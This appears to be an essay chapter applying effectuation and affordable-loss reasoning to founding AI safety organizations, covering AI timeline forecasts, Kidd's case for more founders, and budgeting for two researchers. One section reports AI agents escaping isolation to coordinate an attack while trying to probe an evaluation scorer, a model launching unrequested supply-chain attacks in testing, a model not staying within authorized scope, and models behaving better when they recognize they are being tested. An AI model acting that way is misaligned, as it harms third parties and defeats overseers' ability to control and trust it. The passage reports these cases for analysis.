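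Mauer and colleagues ran three experiments, each varying one kind of uncertainty: unpredictability, goal ambiguity (founders do not know exactly what they want), or isotropy (it is hard to tell which information is relevant). They found that the relationship between the environment and the two methods was more complicated than earlier work had suggested, and concluded that the search method has to match both the idea and its context. *Simulating the clash of effectual and causal processes* (Schlueter and Brettel, 2011), which presented early results from two of the team, reported that effectual strategies can be superior under ordinary risk, even when founders do not rely on commitments, and that market concentration also matters.

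Market fit is a doubtful measure of success for AI safety organizations. It compares a product with existing demand, so a founder who creates a new kind of demand gets no credit. It also measures only what people want to buy, so a tool that AI developers like could score 100% without making anyone safer.

In a third model, even an effectual founder has to predict something. Sterzel (2023), in *Effectuation entwickeln*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards, to see whether a simulated founder could discover effectual behaviour by itself. The founder has limited funds, judges whether each possible customer is genuine, and can pay to change the product to suit that customer. If it mistakes a time-waster for a customer, it can spend money on the wrong product. The founder did learn to behave effectually. It learned well when it limited its losses and also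 paid attention to the market, and its success depended on whether partners or customers committed themselves.

The simulations are decent evidence that effectuation can be worth trying even when uncertainty isn't extreme. A founder can't tell from them whether her own venture is uncertain enough, so she has to check how accurate the forecasts she would use have been.

### How far apart the timelines are

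The forecast of when general AI will arrive has the most influence on AI safety plans and is also among the least settled. On Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events, the July 2026 list of questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions) when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on arrival before 2100, to which the typical respondent gave an 80% chance, so they would be later without that condition.

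Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a very demanding test. Metaculus forecasters put four years between their own two milestones. A founder who reads a forecast for "AGI" therefore needs to know which test the forecaster used and whether her project depends on it. An organization worried about AI-assisted hacking, for example, has no reason to wait until AI can outperform most lawyers.

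Forecast dates have also moved a great deal. Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts for the careers charity 80,000 Hours found that in four years the Metaculus estimate for general AI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, with a median of 2031. By July 2026 the median had moved to 2032. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which the researchers gave this an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

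The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In December it released a revised model that put the full automation of coding years later than the earlier one had. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The faster rate makes the expected date earlier again.

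Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, so none of this shows that these people are careless. But a plan made in 2022 around the researchers' median would have been 13 years off the new median by the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Timelines are therefore among the predictions a venture should avoid depending on, and they also affect how much a founder should be ready to lose.

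### Trends and laws with dates

Some predictions about AI have a better record. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A prediction in 2023 that AI agents would soon handle longer tasks would have been correct.

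The length of tasks that AI agents can complete is easier to forecast in direction than in rate. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months on a stricter version of the measure, and the longer record suggests seven months. Over one year, task length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 with a seven-month doubling time, 8 with a four-month one, and 17 with an 89-day one. Researchers designing a test for next year's agents can safely assume that those agents will handle longer tasks, but they should make the test's tasks easy to extend.

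The measure is also reaching its limit. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it already put one model at "at least 16 hours". The trend may well continue, but founders who use it to plan will have less reliable data to check it against.

Legal deadlines can change shortly before they arrive, even though they look firm enough to plan around. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. European lawmakers had set August 2, 2026 as the date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. Less than a week before that deadline, on July 27, an amending law came into force that postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that had hired staff to sell compliance tests in August would have had to pay them for another 16 months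 before the first duties applied.

A legal date is still far better than a guess about AGI, because legislators have to act in public to change it. But a founder can't conclude from it that anyone will buy from her, because a developer might meet the law's requirements with its own staff.

The two researchers could sort their main predictions like this:

| Prediction | Record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
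| Agents will carry out longer tasks next year | Right every year so far, at varying speed | Rely on the direction and hedge the speed |
| European duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 | Lawmakers have already postponed them once | Hedge, with customers who want tests anyway |
| Powerful AI arrives by a given year | Medians decades apart, with large revisions | Design around it |
| One of ten developers accepts a free trial this month | None, but the answer comes within weeks | Rely on it provisionally and find out |

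### Evidence on how hard alignment is

There is no equivalent of METR's chart for alignment difficulty. Researchers don't agree on a unit for measuring that difficulty, and the evidence from the past year or so supports both hopeful and gloomy readings.

In the most alarming case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

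In September The Next Web reported on the AI Security Institute's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (one that spreads through software other people install) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The increase may be a sign that alignment is getting worse as models improve, but part of it may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack, because only completed attacks counted.

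Some results are more encouraging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% of cases in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also behaved better when they recognized that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

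Testing has also caught problems early. The AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. An optimist can point out that the tests worked and the company acted on them, but a pessimist will answer that a leading developer still couldn't make its best model reliably stay within bounds, and that tests catch only the behaviour models show while being tested.

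I don't expect a founder to settle this argument, and the two researchers don't need to. Their tests record when an agent exceeds its permissions, which current agents have been shown to do. The tests are therefore useful whether the underlying problem turns out to be easy or hard, provided the researchers do not advertise a pass as proof of safety. By contrast, a laboratory founded to develop a wholly new theory of alignment is betting that current methods will fail.

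### Whether anyone can still calculate expected returns

Someone who prefers causal reasoning can reply that a founder can still calculate when forecasters disagree, by averaging their probabilities or giving more weight to forecasters with better records. On this view, anyone willing to bet on an event already has a probability for it, however shaky, even if they refuse to write it down.

The reply is right about timelines. Suppose a three-year training programme for safety researchers is worth 10 if powerful AI takes more than three years to arrive and nothing if it comes sooner, while a short policy project is worth 6 in either case. One forecaster gives a 40% chance that it will take more than three years, and another gives 95%. The programme's expected return is 4 according to the first forecaster and 9.5 according to the second. If the founder trusts both equally, it is 6.75, so she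 should choose the programme. She doesn't need an exact probability, only to know whether it is above 60%, which it is unless she puts more than about 64% of her trust in the first forecaster.

Using forecasts this way is better than ignoring them. In Sarasvathy's terms, the date of a well-defined milestone resembles an urn that holds unknown numbers of coloured balls. Forecasters disagree about the likely date, but they know what they are predicting, and each new model gives them more evidence, like another draw from the urn.

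The values are a bigger problem than the probabilities. The founder made up the 10 and the 6. What trained researchers are worth depends on how hard alignment is, which approaches work, what AI developers do with the results, and whether others are already doing the same thing. Some outcomes that matter may not be on the list at all. The uncertainty about these values looks much more Knightian, and averaging forecasters does not help because few of them have forecast anything similar.

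The unreliability of forecasts is easy to exaggerate. Safety researchers had worried for years about AI systems that escape their test environments or try to game their scores, so the details of the Hugging Face attack were more surprising than the kind of attack it was. People who think carefully can list some of what might happen, but they are much worse at judging how much a particular project would help.

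A founder can calculate each option's expected return with the most optimistic forecaster's numbers, again with the most pessimistic one's, and then with the values she invented halved and doubled. If the same option has the highest expected return each time, the forecasts are good enough for that decision, and she has no reason to avoid using expected return. If the best option keeps changing, the result depends mostly on her own assumptions, and she would do better to pick a project that is useful across the range of forecasts and small enough to change.

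She can do all this without deciding whether the future of AI involves true Knightian uncertainty, because effectual methods also had an advantage in the simulations under ordinary risk. The policy project and the training programme may both be irrelevant for the two researchers, since they know how to test agents and have never trained anyone.

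## Starting from the skills, knowledge and contacts a founder has

Sarasvathy would tell the two researchers to list their skills, knowledge and contacts, think of several ventures that these allow, and pick one that can start now. She thinks founders can make the list and rule out ventures that risk more than they can afford to lose in one day, and start talking to people the next.

### From a list of means to several ventures

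"Who I am" covers a founder's abilities, tastes and values. "What I know" covers her education, training and work experience, and "whom I know" covers friends, former colleagues and anyone they might introduce her to.

Sarasvathy deliberately leaves money off her list of what founders start with. She thinks that founders who begin by counting money or time immediately notice what they lack, and that knowledge and contacts, unlike money, don't run out when used. Contacts can also run out, though, since a friend who has made three introductions may not make a fourth. Still, the advice helps people who think they can't start until they have a grant.

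She then has the founder ask "What can I do?" where a causal planner would ask "What should I do?". Her fuller version asks which actions are "doable and worth doing". She uses an umbrella to show how many ends one thing can serve. When asked what they could do with one, people suggest using it as a walking stick, a basket, a weapon or a work of art, and companies as different as Travelers Insurance and Citibank have built on the idea of an umbrella.

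Sarasvathy acknowledges that founders' first ideas tend to be routine parts of how they already live, and are unlikely to be brilliant. She expects the novelty to come later, from the people who join. Effectual entrepreneurs do still start with a general aspiration, according to Perry et al. (2012).

### One cook and several businesses

In her 2001 article, Sarasvathy illustrated this step with an imaginary Indian restaurant, Curry in a Hurry, whose founder can cook but has little money. In the causal version, as the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition* retells it, the founder researches the restaurant market in her city, chooses a location, divides the diners into segments and targets those with the best estimated return. She designs a restaurant for them, raises the money and hires a team before she opens and cooks for anyone.

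In the effectual version, she asks what she could do with her cooking skills and her friends. She might persuade an established restaurant owner to become her partner, or sell Indian food from a counter in someone else's fast-food restaurant. Or she might take lunch to friends who work downtown and let their colleagues taste it, which could grow into a delivery service.

What she does next depends on who buys and why:

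- If her regular customers are working women who are short of time, she can open more outlets near offices like theirs.
- If they like the food as exotic entertainment, she can cater and plan parties.
- If they are curious about India, she can teach cooking and then Indian culture, or organize tours.
- If they mainly enjoy talking to her, she can drop the food and become a motivational consultant.

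The customers who want conversation come from Sarasvathy's own lunch business in Mumbai. She invented the cook and the other customers, and she includes no version in which everyone turns down the food, which limits what the example can prove. But it does show that "open a restaurant" was only a guess about what the cook's skills were good for.

A safety founder who starts from existing skills, knowledge and contacts should worry about ending up with a successful business that no longer works on AI safety. For example, two researchers might go from testing AI agents to selling office software.

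### What the two researchers could found

Suppose that one of the researchers used to build software for hospitals and writes well, and that the other has friends at an AI developer. Both are patient with tedious work such as writing and scoring test tasks. Their contacts also include a manager at a hospital and a law lecturer who advises on AI policy. They could found at least five organizations:

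| Organization | Means it would use | First step this month | How it might affect risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that tests agents for AI developers | Testing skill, friends at the developer | Offer a free trial test | Developers fix faults before release |
| Company that tests agents for businesses that use them | Testing skill, hospital manager | Test the hospital's booking agent | Buyers avoid agents that exceed their permissions |
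| Nonprofit that publishes comparisons of agents | Testing skill, good writing | Test five public agents and post the results | Developers face public pressure, and lawmakers get evidence |
| Nonprofit that investigates accidents involving agents | Skill at reading records, law lecturer | Write up one known accident | Developers and regulators learn from failures |
| Company that sells practice tasks for training agents | Skill at writing and scoring tasks | Adapt twenty test tasks and send them to a friend | It may increase risk by making agents more capable |

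The company that sells practice tasks fits the researchers' means as well as the other options do. A task with an automatic score can be used to train an agent as easily as to test one, and training tasks might well pay best. If the researchers consider only what they can do, they have no reason to rule this company out.

Sarasvathy's answer comes from "who I am". She found that expert entrepreneurs are clearer about their values than their preferences, and that they tend to define values as things they will not do. Someone who rules out junk food can still choose among many other meals. Similarly, the researchers could agree before they start not to sell tasks that make agents generally more capable, while still allowing tasks that train agents to stay within their permissions.

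They don't have to choose among the other four yet. If they test five public agents and write up the results, they will have something to publish and a sample of their work to show the hospital or the developer. A first step that is useful for several possible organizations is better than one that is useful for only one.

### Kidd's case for more founders

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, thinks too few people in AI safety get even this far. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), he argued that the field gives founders and field-builders (people who recruit and train others) less status than researchers and prolific writers, and that this drives talented founders away.

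Kidd's main argument is that a good founder creates jobs for other people, so one more founder can add more to the field than one more researcher. He writes that applications from would-be MATS mentors are growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from would-be researchers even faster, while the number of researchers deployed is growing by a factor of only 1.25. He discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years.

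If the number of researchers grew by a factor of 1.25 a year, it would be about six times as large after eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would take a factor of about 1.33 a year, and growing a hundredfold about 1.78. The current rate is slightly below the bottom of Kidd's range and far below the top. The figures also come from a single programme, and a rise in applications does not show how many applicants would do useful work.

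Kidd also thinks the people who worry most about an AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while people who win over investors and launch products usually are not. Some of his readers think safety founders ought to be cautious, which is partly a question of how much they can afford to lose. Kidd adds that research jobs often offer better pay, higher status and easier access to advisers, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organizations. Meanwhile, by his figures, the leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold each year.

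Kidd calls his post "a lot of hot takes", says it has less evidence than he would like, and notes that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder. He wrote it with ChatGPT. His account of the incentives is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many capable people would have founded something if the field had treated founders better.

If Kidd is right about temperament, starting from means might suit this field unusually well. A cautious researcher who would never pitch to an investor could still test five agents and publish what she found. Kidd instead recommends that she start by writing a one-page pitch or a theory of change (an explanation of how the work is supposed to lead to the result she wants), showing it to people she knows, and applying to an incubator.

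### Where incubators start

Incubators help people start organizations by giving them advice, introductions and sometimes money. Catalyze Impact and the Constellation Incubator accept people without an idea, while Atlas Computing starts from a problem. Many programmes fall between these approaches. Fifty Years helps AI researchers create start-ups, so it begins with what its founders know. Graduates of BlueDot's AI strategy course can apply for funding or an incubation week. The LessWrong directory lists a collection of project ideas from Catalyze, so people who arrive at Catalyze without an idea don't have to rely only on their skills, knowledge and contacts.

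The directory describes these programmes but doesn't report how the organizations they produced have fared. The nearest thing to a result is Kidd's list of organizations that Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and venture fund, helped to launch: Goodfire, AIUC, Lucid Computing, Transluce, Seismic, AVERI and Fathom. The list doesn't include any that failed, and some of the seven might have started without help. Kidd answers the objection that great founders don't need incubators by noting that Y Combinator has produced some great start-ups. But Y Combinator chooses its founders from a large number of applicants, so their success can't show how much it helped them.

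### How METR and MATS began

METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, led the team. By the time it became a separate organization in 2023, the team had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR's history follows the effectual order in some ways. The team began with people who had relevant skills and contacts, and they did the work before they had their own organization. While the parent nonprofit handled the payroll, they could find out whether AI developers would let outsiders test their models. But they also had a definite problem in mind from early on, since they wanted to know whether models could do dangerous things. METR's success is therefore evidence for starting small inside a host, which the two researchers could also do, but poor evidence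 for starting without a problem.

Kidd's path depended more on chance contacts. In the BlueDot Stories podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he describes moving from quantum physics in Australia to AI safety in Berkeley after discovering effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) during a doctorate he almost didn't finish. He writes that he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow without a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in December 2021 and January 2022.

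A founder can add to "whom I know", but some have more chances to do so than others. Kidd says that grantmakers and other influential people spend time at a few shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, and that founders without access to these offices are at a disadvantage. For such founders, introductions may be the most useful thing an incubator offers.

### Easy problems and important ones

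The most serious objection to starting from means is that it leads founders to work on what is easy for them, which may do little to reduce risk. Several replies to Kidd's post make a version of this argument. One commenter writes that keeping people on the right problem is very hard, and that they tend to slip towards an easier but useless one. The commenter thinks MATS did this when it replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment.

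Another commenter thinks more people should found organizations but is wary of encouraging everyone. Safety organizations lack the market that corrects start-ups, so their founders need their own understanding of the problem and their own way of noticing mistakes. The commenter expects young founders without these to end up selling large developers practice tasks for training AI, like the fifth organization in the researchers' table, and suspects that this makes things worse.

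Kidd replies that he knows of only two companies of this kind that came out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The commenter answers that the business has only recently become very profitable and predicts many more such companies within a year or two. Kidd's count is a fair reply about the past, but it doesn't address the prediction or show how many of the 150 organizations reduce risk.

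The two of them also disagree about whether MATS has drifted. Kidd says its acceptance rate fell from 33% of applicants in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He says mentors' ratings of the participants, their later jobs and their coding scores have all improved. The commenter replies that these figures mostly measure skill in machine learning, and would also improve if MATS had drifted towards whatever AI companies want to hire for. Kidd accepts that the mentors have shifted from theoretical to empirical research, and is pleased about it.

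The figures fit both accounts. They show that MATS has become much more selective, but whether it now selects people for the right work depends on whether empirical research is what alignment needs. Drift would also look like this from inside an organization, because each year's choices would seem sensible and the measured results would improve without anyone deciding to work on something less important.

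Sarasvathy accepts part of the objection, admitting that founders who are not tied to goals can reach dead ends. But she argues that effectuation is a way of finding goals worth pursuing, with values to guide the search. She also writes that what people already know limits what they can recognize as means or as possible ends. This makes the problem worse for specialists, since two people who know how to test agents will probably see a need for agent tests wherever they look.

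### When to start from the problem

Suppose a project's value is the importance of its problem multiplied by the founder's chance of making real progress on it. An incubator offers the researchers a problem with an importance of 100, but they know little about the subject and have a 5% chance, so the project's value is 5. Testing agents has an importance of only 10, but they have a 60% chance, so its value is 6 and they should do that. If the incubator's problem had an importance of 1,000, that project's value would be 50, and they should choose it and start learning the subject.

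So a founder should start from the problem when problems differ in importance much more than her chances of solving them do. Many people in AI safety believe that problems do differ this much. But these are estimates, and a problem often ranks first partly because someone overestimated its importance. If the true value of the incubator's problem is nearer 100 than 1,000, the researchers were right to stay with what they know.

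An incubator can avoid part of this trade-off. Instead of giving its problem to two people with a 5% chance of success, it can look for someone with a 40% chance, as Atlas Computing tries to do. This is the strongest argument for choosing the problem first, and it applies much more to incubators than to founders, who can't replace themselves with someone better suited to the problem. But a founder who is given a problem may not understand why the incubator chose it, and so may not notice when it stops mattering.

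AI safety meets some of Sarasvathy's conditions for each approach. In a passage quoted in the foreword to her 2008 book, she writes that causal strategies are useful when the future is predictable, goals are clear, and the environment does not depend on what the founder does, and that effectual strategies are useful in the opposite conditions. The future of AI safety is unpredictable, but its general aim is fairly clear. Its environment depends on human action, though mostly on the actions of a few large companies and governments.

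Starting from the problem works better when somebody can describe a specific gap, could tell if it had been filled, and can recruit people to fill it. For example, an incubator that wanted a public record of accidents involving AI agents could already write a job description. Starting from the founder's means works better when the problem is still vague, the founder has a rare skill, and she will find out quickly whether her work is useful.

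Most individual founders would do well to combine the two. They can list a few problems that people with different views all consider serious, then choose among them based on their own skills, knowledge and contacts. The two researchers' problem qualifies, because AI agents already exceed their permissions and the researchers can detect it. But the organization that suits them best may not be the most useful one. METR and the AI Security Institute already test the most advanced models, while perhaps nobody is testing the hospital's booking agent. The hospital would be an easy first customer, but a booking agent is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster that made the researchers want to start an organization.

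## Setting a limit on what can be lost

The two researchers have $150,000 in savings, and either of them could get a well-paid job. Before they test the hospital's booking agent or anything else, they need to decide whether to give up that pay and how much of the savings to spend. Sarasvathy and her colleagues call this the "plunge decision" and apply the affordable-loss principle to it.

### The decision tree for leaving a job

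In *The Affordable Loss Principle*, Sarasvathy (2006) imagines a man with a good job and $250,000 to invest. He thinks his venture needs $2 million to start and will break even in two years. If he reasons causally, he has to raise the other $1.75 million before he resigns. If he reasons effectually, he asks whether he could stand to lose the $250,000 and two years, and then have to look for a job again. He is almost 40, his children will soon leave for college, and he decides he could. He then designs a venture he can start with what he has, and he may never need the $1.75 million.

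Sarasvathy draws the causal version as a decision tree, a diagram with a branch for each choice and each result:

- *S* is what he gets if he stays. It stands for the net present value of his future pay, which is what that stream of income is worth as a single sum today.
- *I* is what he invests if he starts the venture.
- *p* is the probability that the venture succeeds, and *R* is the return if it does.
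- *q* is the probability that it fails, so *q* = 1 − *p*. If it fails, he loses *I*.

He should start if

*pR* − *qI* > *S*.

Sarasvathy doesn't put numbers into the formula. (The $2 million in her story is the cost of starting the venture, not its return.) Suppose that *R* is $2 million, *I* is $250,000 and *S* is $300,000. If *p* is 0.20, the left side is $400,000 − $200,000 = $200,000, and he should stay in his job. If *p* is 0.25, it is $500,000 − $187,500 = $312,500, and he should start the venture.

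The answer changes at *p* = (*S* + *I*) / (*R* + *I*), which is about 24.4% here. Nobody can tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance for a venture that doesn't exist yet. Even if he found 100 similar ventures and 20 had succeeded, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

The other numbers are just as uncertain. He would need a 31% chance of success if the return were $1.5 million, but only 17% if it were $3 million. *R* must also be the gain after he has recovered his investment, because the formula subtracts *I* only when the venture fails. If he mistakenly uses the total payoff, the true break-even point is 27.5%, and a 25% chance is no longer enough.

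*S* is the most problematic term. A man who can return to a similar job in two years gives up two years of pay, or $300,000 on a salary of $150,000. But Sarasvathy defines *S* as the value of all his future income from the job. If that means ten more years, *S* is $1.5 million before discounting, and he needs a 78% chance of success. Nothing in the formula determines which figure he should use.

Sarasvathy objects that the tree assumes the founder can list the possible outcomes and predict their size, that the outcomes do not overlap, and that nothing the founder does will change them. The last assumption is false for most founders, who are trying to raise *p*. She still thinks a cap on *I* is useful to someone who trusts the tree, because it limits the worst case.

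### Three ways to rely on the tree less

Staged investment, which economists call real options, lets the founder quit at the end of each stage. Suppose he spends $50,000 on a first stage with a 40% chance of success, and puts in the other $200,000 only if it succeeds. The second stage then has a 50% chance. His overall chance is still 20%, but the expected return is now

$400,000 − (0.6 × $50,000) − (0.2 × $250,000) = $320,000.

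This is above $300,000, so he should start. Staging has reversed the decision without making the venture more likely to succeed. It does this only because he learns something from the first stage. He still has to estimate *R* and *S*, and now two probabilities. Adner and Levinthal, whom Sarasvathy quotes, also object that real options theory assumes a firm buys access to a fixed set of opportunities, when firms can create new ones along the way.

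The second method, min-max, is for a founder who has already decided to leave and is choosing among ventures. In decision theory, the term usually means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Sarasvathy's version, the founder first fixes *I* at what he can afford to lose, so every venture has the same worst outcome and he picks the one with the highest *R*. He therefore needs a reliable forecast of every venture's return.

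Affordable loss drops that requirement too.

| Method | Rule | What the founder has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Start if *pR* − *qI* > *S* | *p*, *R*, *I* and *S* |
| Staged investment | Continue only if the last stage succeeded | The same, with a probability for each stage |
| Min-max | Fix *I*, then pick the highest *R* | *R* for every venture |
| Affordable loss | Start if he could bear to lose *I* and would still think the attempt worthwhile | His own finances and commitment |

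Sarasvathy goes too far when she writes that affordable loss makes uncertainty "irrelevant" to the entrepreneur. The man in her example is still forecasting when he assumes that an employer will want him in two years, though this is much easier to forecast than the return on a company that has no product.

She adds that a would-be founder who stays in a job gives up the return they might have earned by founding, which "may be arbitrarily high" under Knightian uncertainty. She concludes that the decision isn't a tree, since the value of each branch depends on the other. The conclusion seems unnecessary, because anyone who compares two branches already counts what they give up by choosing either.

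Founders of AI safety organizations who believe that doing nothing could end in catastrophe can use that belief to justify any loss, including their homes and their health. A limit on losses only works if they set it without considering how much is at stake.

### Why the limit has to come first

In *Affordable Loss*, Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2009) argue that founders pay more attention to possible losses than to possible gains because the losses are concrete. A founder can look up her savings, but she has to guess at her future customers.

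They also argue that a founder who sets a cap accepts that she may lose that amount and commits to quitting, or at least seriously considering it, once it is gone. They expect this to protect founders against escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more money into a failing project because so much has already gone into it.

Their main example is Tom Fatjo, a Houston accountant who borrowed $7,000 in 1970 to buy a garbage truck. For more than a year he collected garbage from 4 a.m. and then changed into a suit for his office job. He eventually left accounting and built the waste company Browning-Ferris. Sarasvathy thinks his decision to leave illustrates affordable loss, because he faced the worst case and went ahead anyway. But Fatjo recalls committing himself to "whatever it takes", which sets no limit on what he could lose. The time he spent running one truck while keeping his salary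 is a much better example of the principle than his decision to quit.

Other famous founders ignored the principle. Dew and colleagues mention that the potter Josiah Wedgwood bet everything he owned at least once, but they know of no historical study of how such founders took risks.

Feelings about money can also make a loss seem affordable when it isn't. People keep money in separate mental accounts, and they risk an inheritance more readily than a pension. Fred Smith put a $2 million inheritance into FedEx, along with his sister's $2 million. Founders who pay by credit card feel the cost less when they spend. Dew and colleagues predict that both effects will make people more likely to start ventures. That may be true, but credit card debt costs more than using the same sum from savings, so founders may lose more without feeling it. They should work out what they can afford to lose from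 their bank statements.

They also predict that people who use affordable loss will start ventures more often than people who calculate expected returns, even when the expected return is negative. They derived this prediction from theory and did not test it. A founder is entitled to make that choice if she would lose only her own money, but her right to make it is much less clear when other people share the loss.

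### What seven founders in Curaçao could and would lose

Martina (2019), in *Toward a theory of affordable loss*, studied how founders set a limit on what they can lose. He interviewed the founders of seven ventures in Curaçao, including a music-streaming service, an iPad game and a mobile payment system. He concluded that affordable loss has two parts, which founders consider one after the other.

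The limit depends on founders' ability, or how much they could put at risk in any venture, and their willingness, or how much they would put into this particular one. Ability determines which projects they can build. Martina thinks the two are connected by loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Founders measure a loss against what they already have rather than what they hope to earn, and decide how much of it they are prepared to give up. He quotes a test from Sarasvathy's later work, in which founders assume the venture is certain to fail and ask whether it would still be worth attempting.

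Founders' ability to bear a loss depended on more than money. The founder of PostCo, which made a mailbox that notified people when post arrived, got the wood from his uncle, a carpenter, and made a sensor from two old cables because he couldn't afford one. The music service shared an employee with another company, where one of the service's founders was a director, so that the employee could be on a payroll. Founders also counted their time and knowledge.

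Founders' willingness to continue depended on emotion as well as money. The founder of a security company had heard that people were willing to invest, but never approached them because he had "practically shut down emotionally". By contrast, the creator of the iPad game wanted to put in more money after his first version flopped. A new developer had offered him a good price, and he wanted to finish the game and be proud of it.

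The iPad game casts some doubt on the claim that affordable loss prevents escalation of commitment. Its creator was in the study because he had used affordable loss, yet he paid again after a disappointing result, partly out of pride. He may have stayed within his means both times, but a founder who sets a new affordable loss after each failure has no useful limit on losses.

Martina's seven ventures can illustrate the two parts of affordable loss, but they can't show how common those parts are. Martina selected founders who already used the method, interviewed only the founder in three of the cases, and did not have independent researchers code the interviews. It is still useful to distinguish what a founder is able to lose from what she is willing to lose, because the two are easy to confuse. A rich founder may be able to lose a great deal but be unwilling to risk it on a project she doesn't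 care about, while a devoted founder may be willing to lose money that her family needs.

### A cap of $90,000 and nine months

The two researchers can use their savings to work out how much they are able to lose. They spend $10,000 a month, and they want to keep six months' expenses, or $60,000, to live on while they look for jobs if the venture fails. That leaves $90,000, enough for nine months.

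To decide how much they are willing to lose, they should each write down a figure before comparing, because otherwise one of them may agree to an amount that only the other is comfortable with. They should also apply the certain-failure test, which asks whether they would be glad to have tested the agents if they knew that the organization would close after nine months. If they would be glad only if it led to a company, the cap is too high.

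Dew and colleagues teach a similar method in four steps. A founder works out what she can afford to lose, decides how much of it to risk on this project, takes the steps that would be worthwhile even if she lost everything she put in, and keeps looking for ways to spend less. They suggest that she might risk only half of what she can afford to lose, so that she can try again. The researchers are putting all $90,000 into one attempt, so they can't try again, but they can spend it in three stages.

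| Stage | Total spent by the end | What they must have secured |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | $30,000 | A published test of five public agents, and one organization that gives them access to its own agent and a member of staff to help |
| Months 4 to 6 | $60,000 | A finished test for that organization, one decision it made differently because of the results, and $10,000 from it or another backer |
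| Months 7 to 9 | $90,000 | Written promises of $60,000, enough for six more months |

If they miss a target, they stop spending their savings, whatever they decide about the project. If they have an even chance of meeting each target, they will spend an average of $30,000 + $15,000 + $7,500 = $52,500, rather than the full $90,000. They could also move the $60,000 reserve into a separate account on the first day, so that people's habit of mental accounting helps protect the money.

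If the venture fails, it will have cost the two founders more than the $90,000 cap. Suppose they could take home $20,000 a month between them in ordinary jobs. After nine months they would have $240,000 in savings, compared with $60,000 if the venture fails. The difference is $180,000, twice the cap. This forgone pay is the *S* of the decision tree, and founders who use affordable loss can forget it because it never reaches their bank account. They can estimate it fairly well from job offers, without forecasting anything about the venture.

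### Nine months out of how many years?

Dew and colleagues argue that founders find losing time less painful than losing money. The value of time is vague, founders can't save it for later, and they can tell themselves that they learned something from the time they lost. One Curaçao founder said that for him the investment was "just time". An AI safety founder should distrust this feeling more than most people should, because she may have little time in which her work can matter.

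If an organization can help only until powerful AI arrives, nine months is 25% of a three-year window and 7.5% of a ten-year one. The researchers designed their plan not to depend on AI timelines, but they need a forecast to judge whether nine months is an acceptable loss.

If they think the two windows are equally likely, they should expect to spend 16.25% of the time available, the average of the two shares. Dividing nine months by the average window, six and a half years, gives 11.5%, which understates the expected share.

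Founders can limit how much their plans depend on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If they decide to risk no more than 10% of the time before then, they can spend about three and a half months if it is three years away, or a full year if it is ten. The three-month first stage fits both limits, so they can start it without settling which forecast is right, then check the latest forecasts before the second stage. By then, someone who expects powerful AI within three years has a real reason to stop, while someone who expects it in ten does not.

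How much a failed venture sets back safety work also depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. If they would have been testing agents at METR, a venture that fails after nine months takes that time away from useful work, though the published test of five agents will still exist. Safety work loses very little if they would have been building hospital software.

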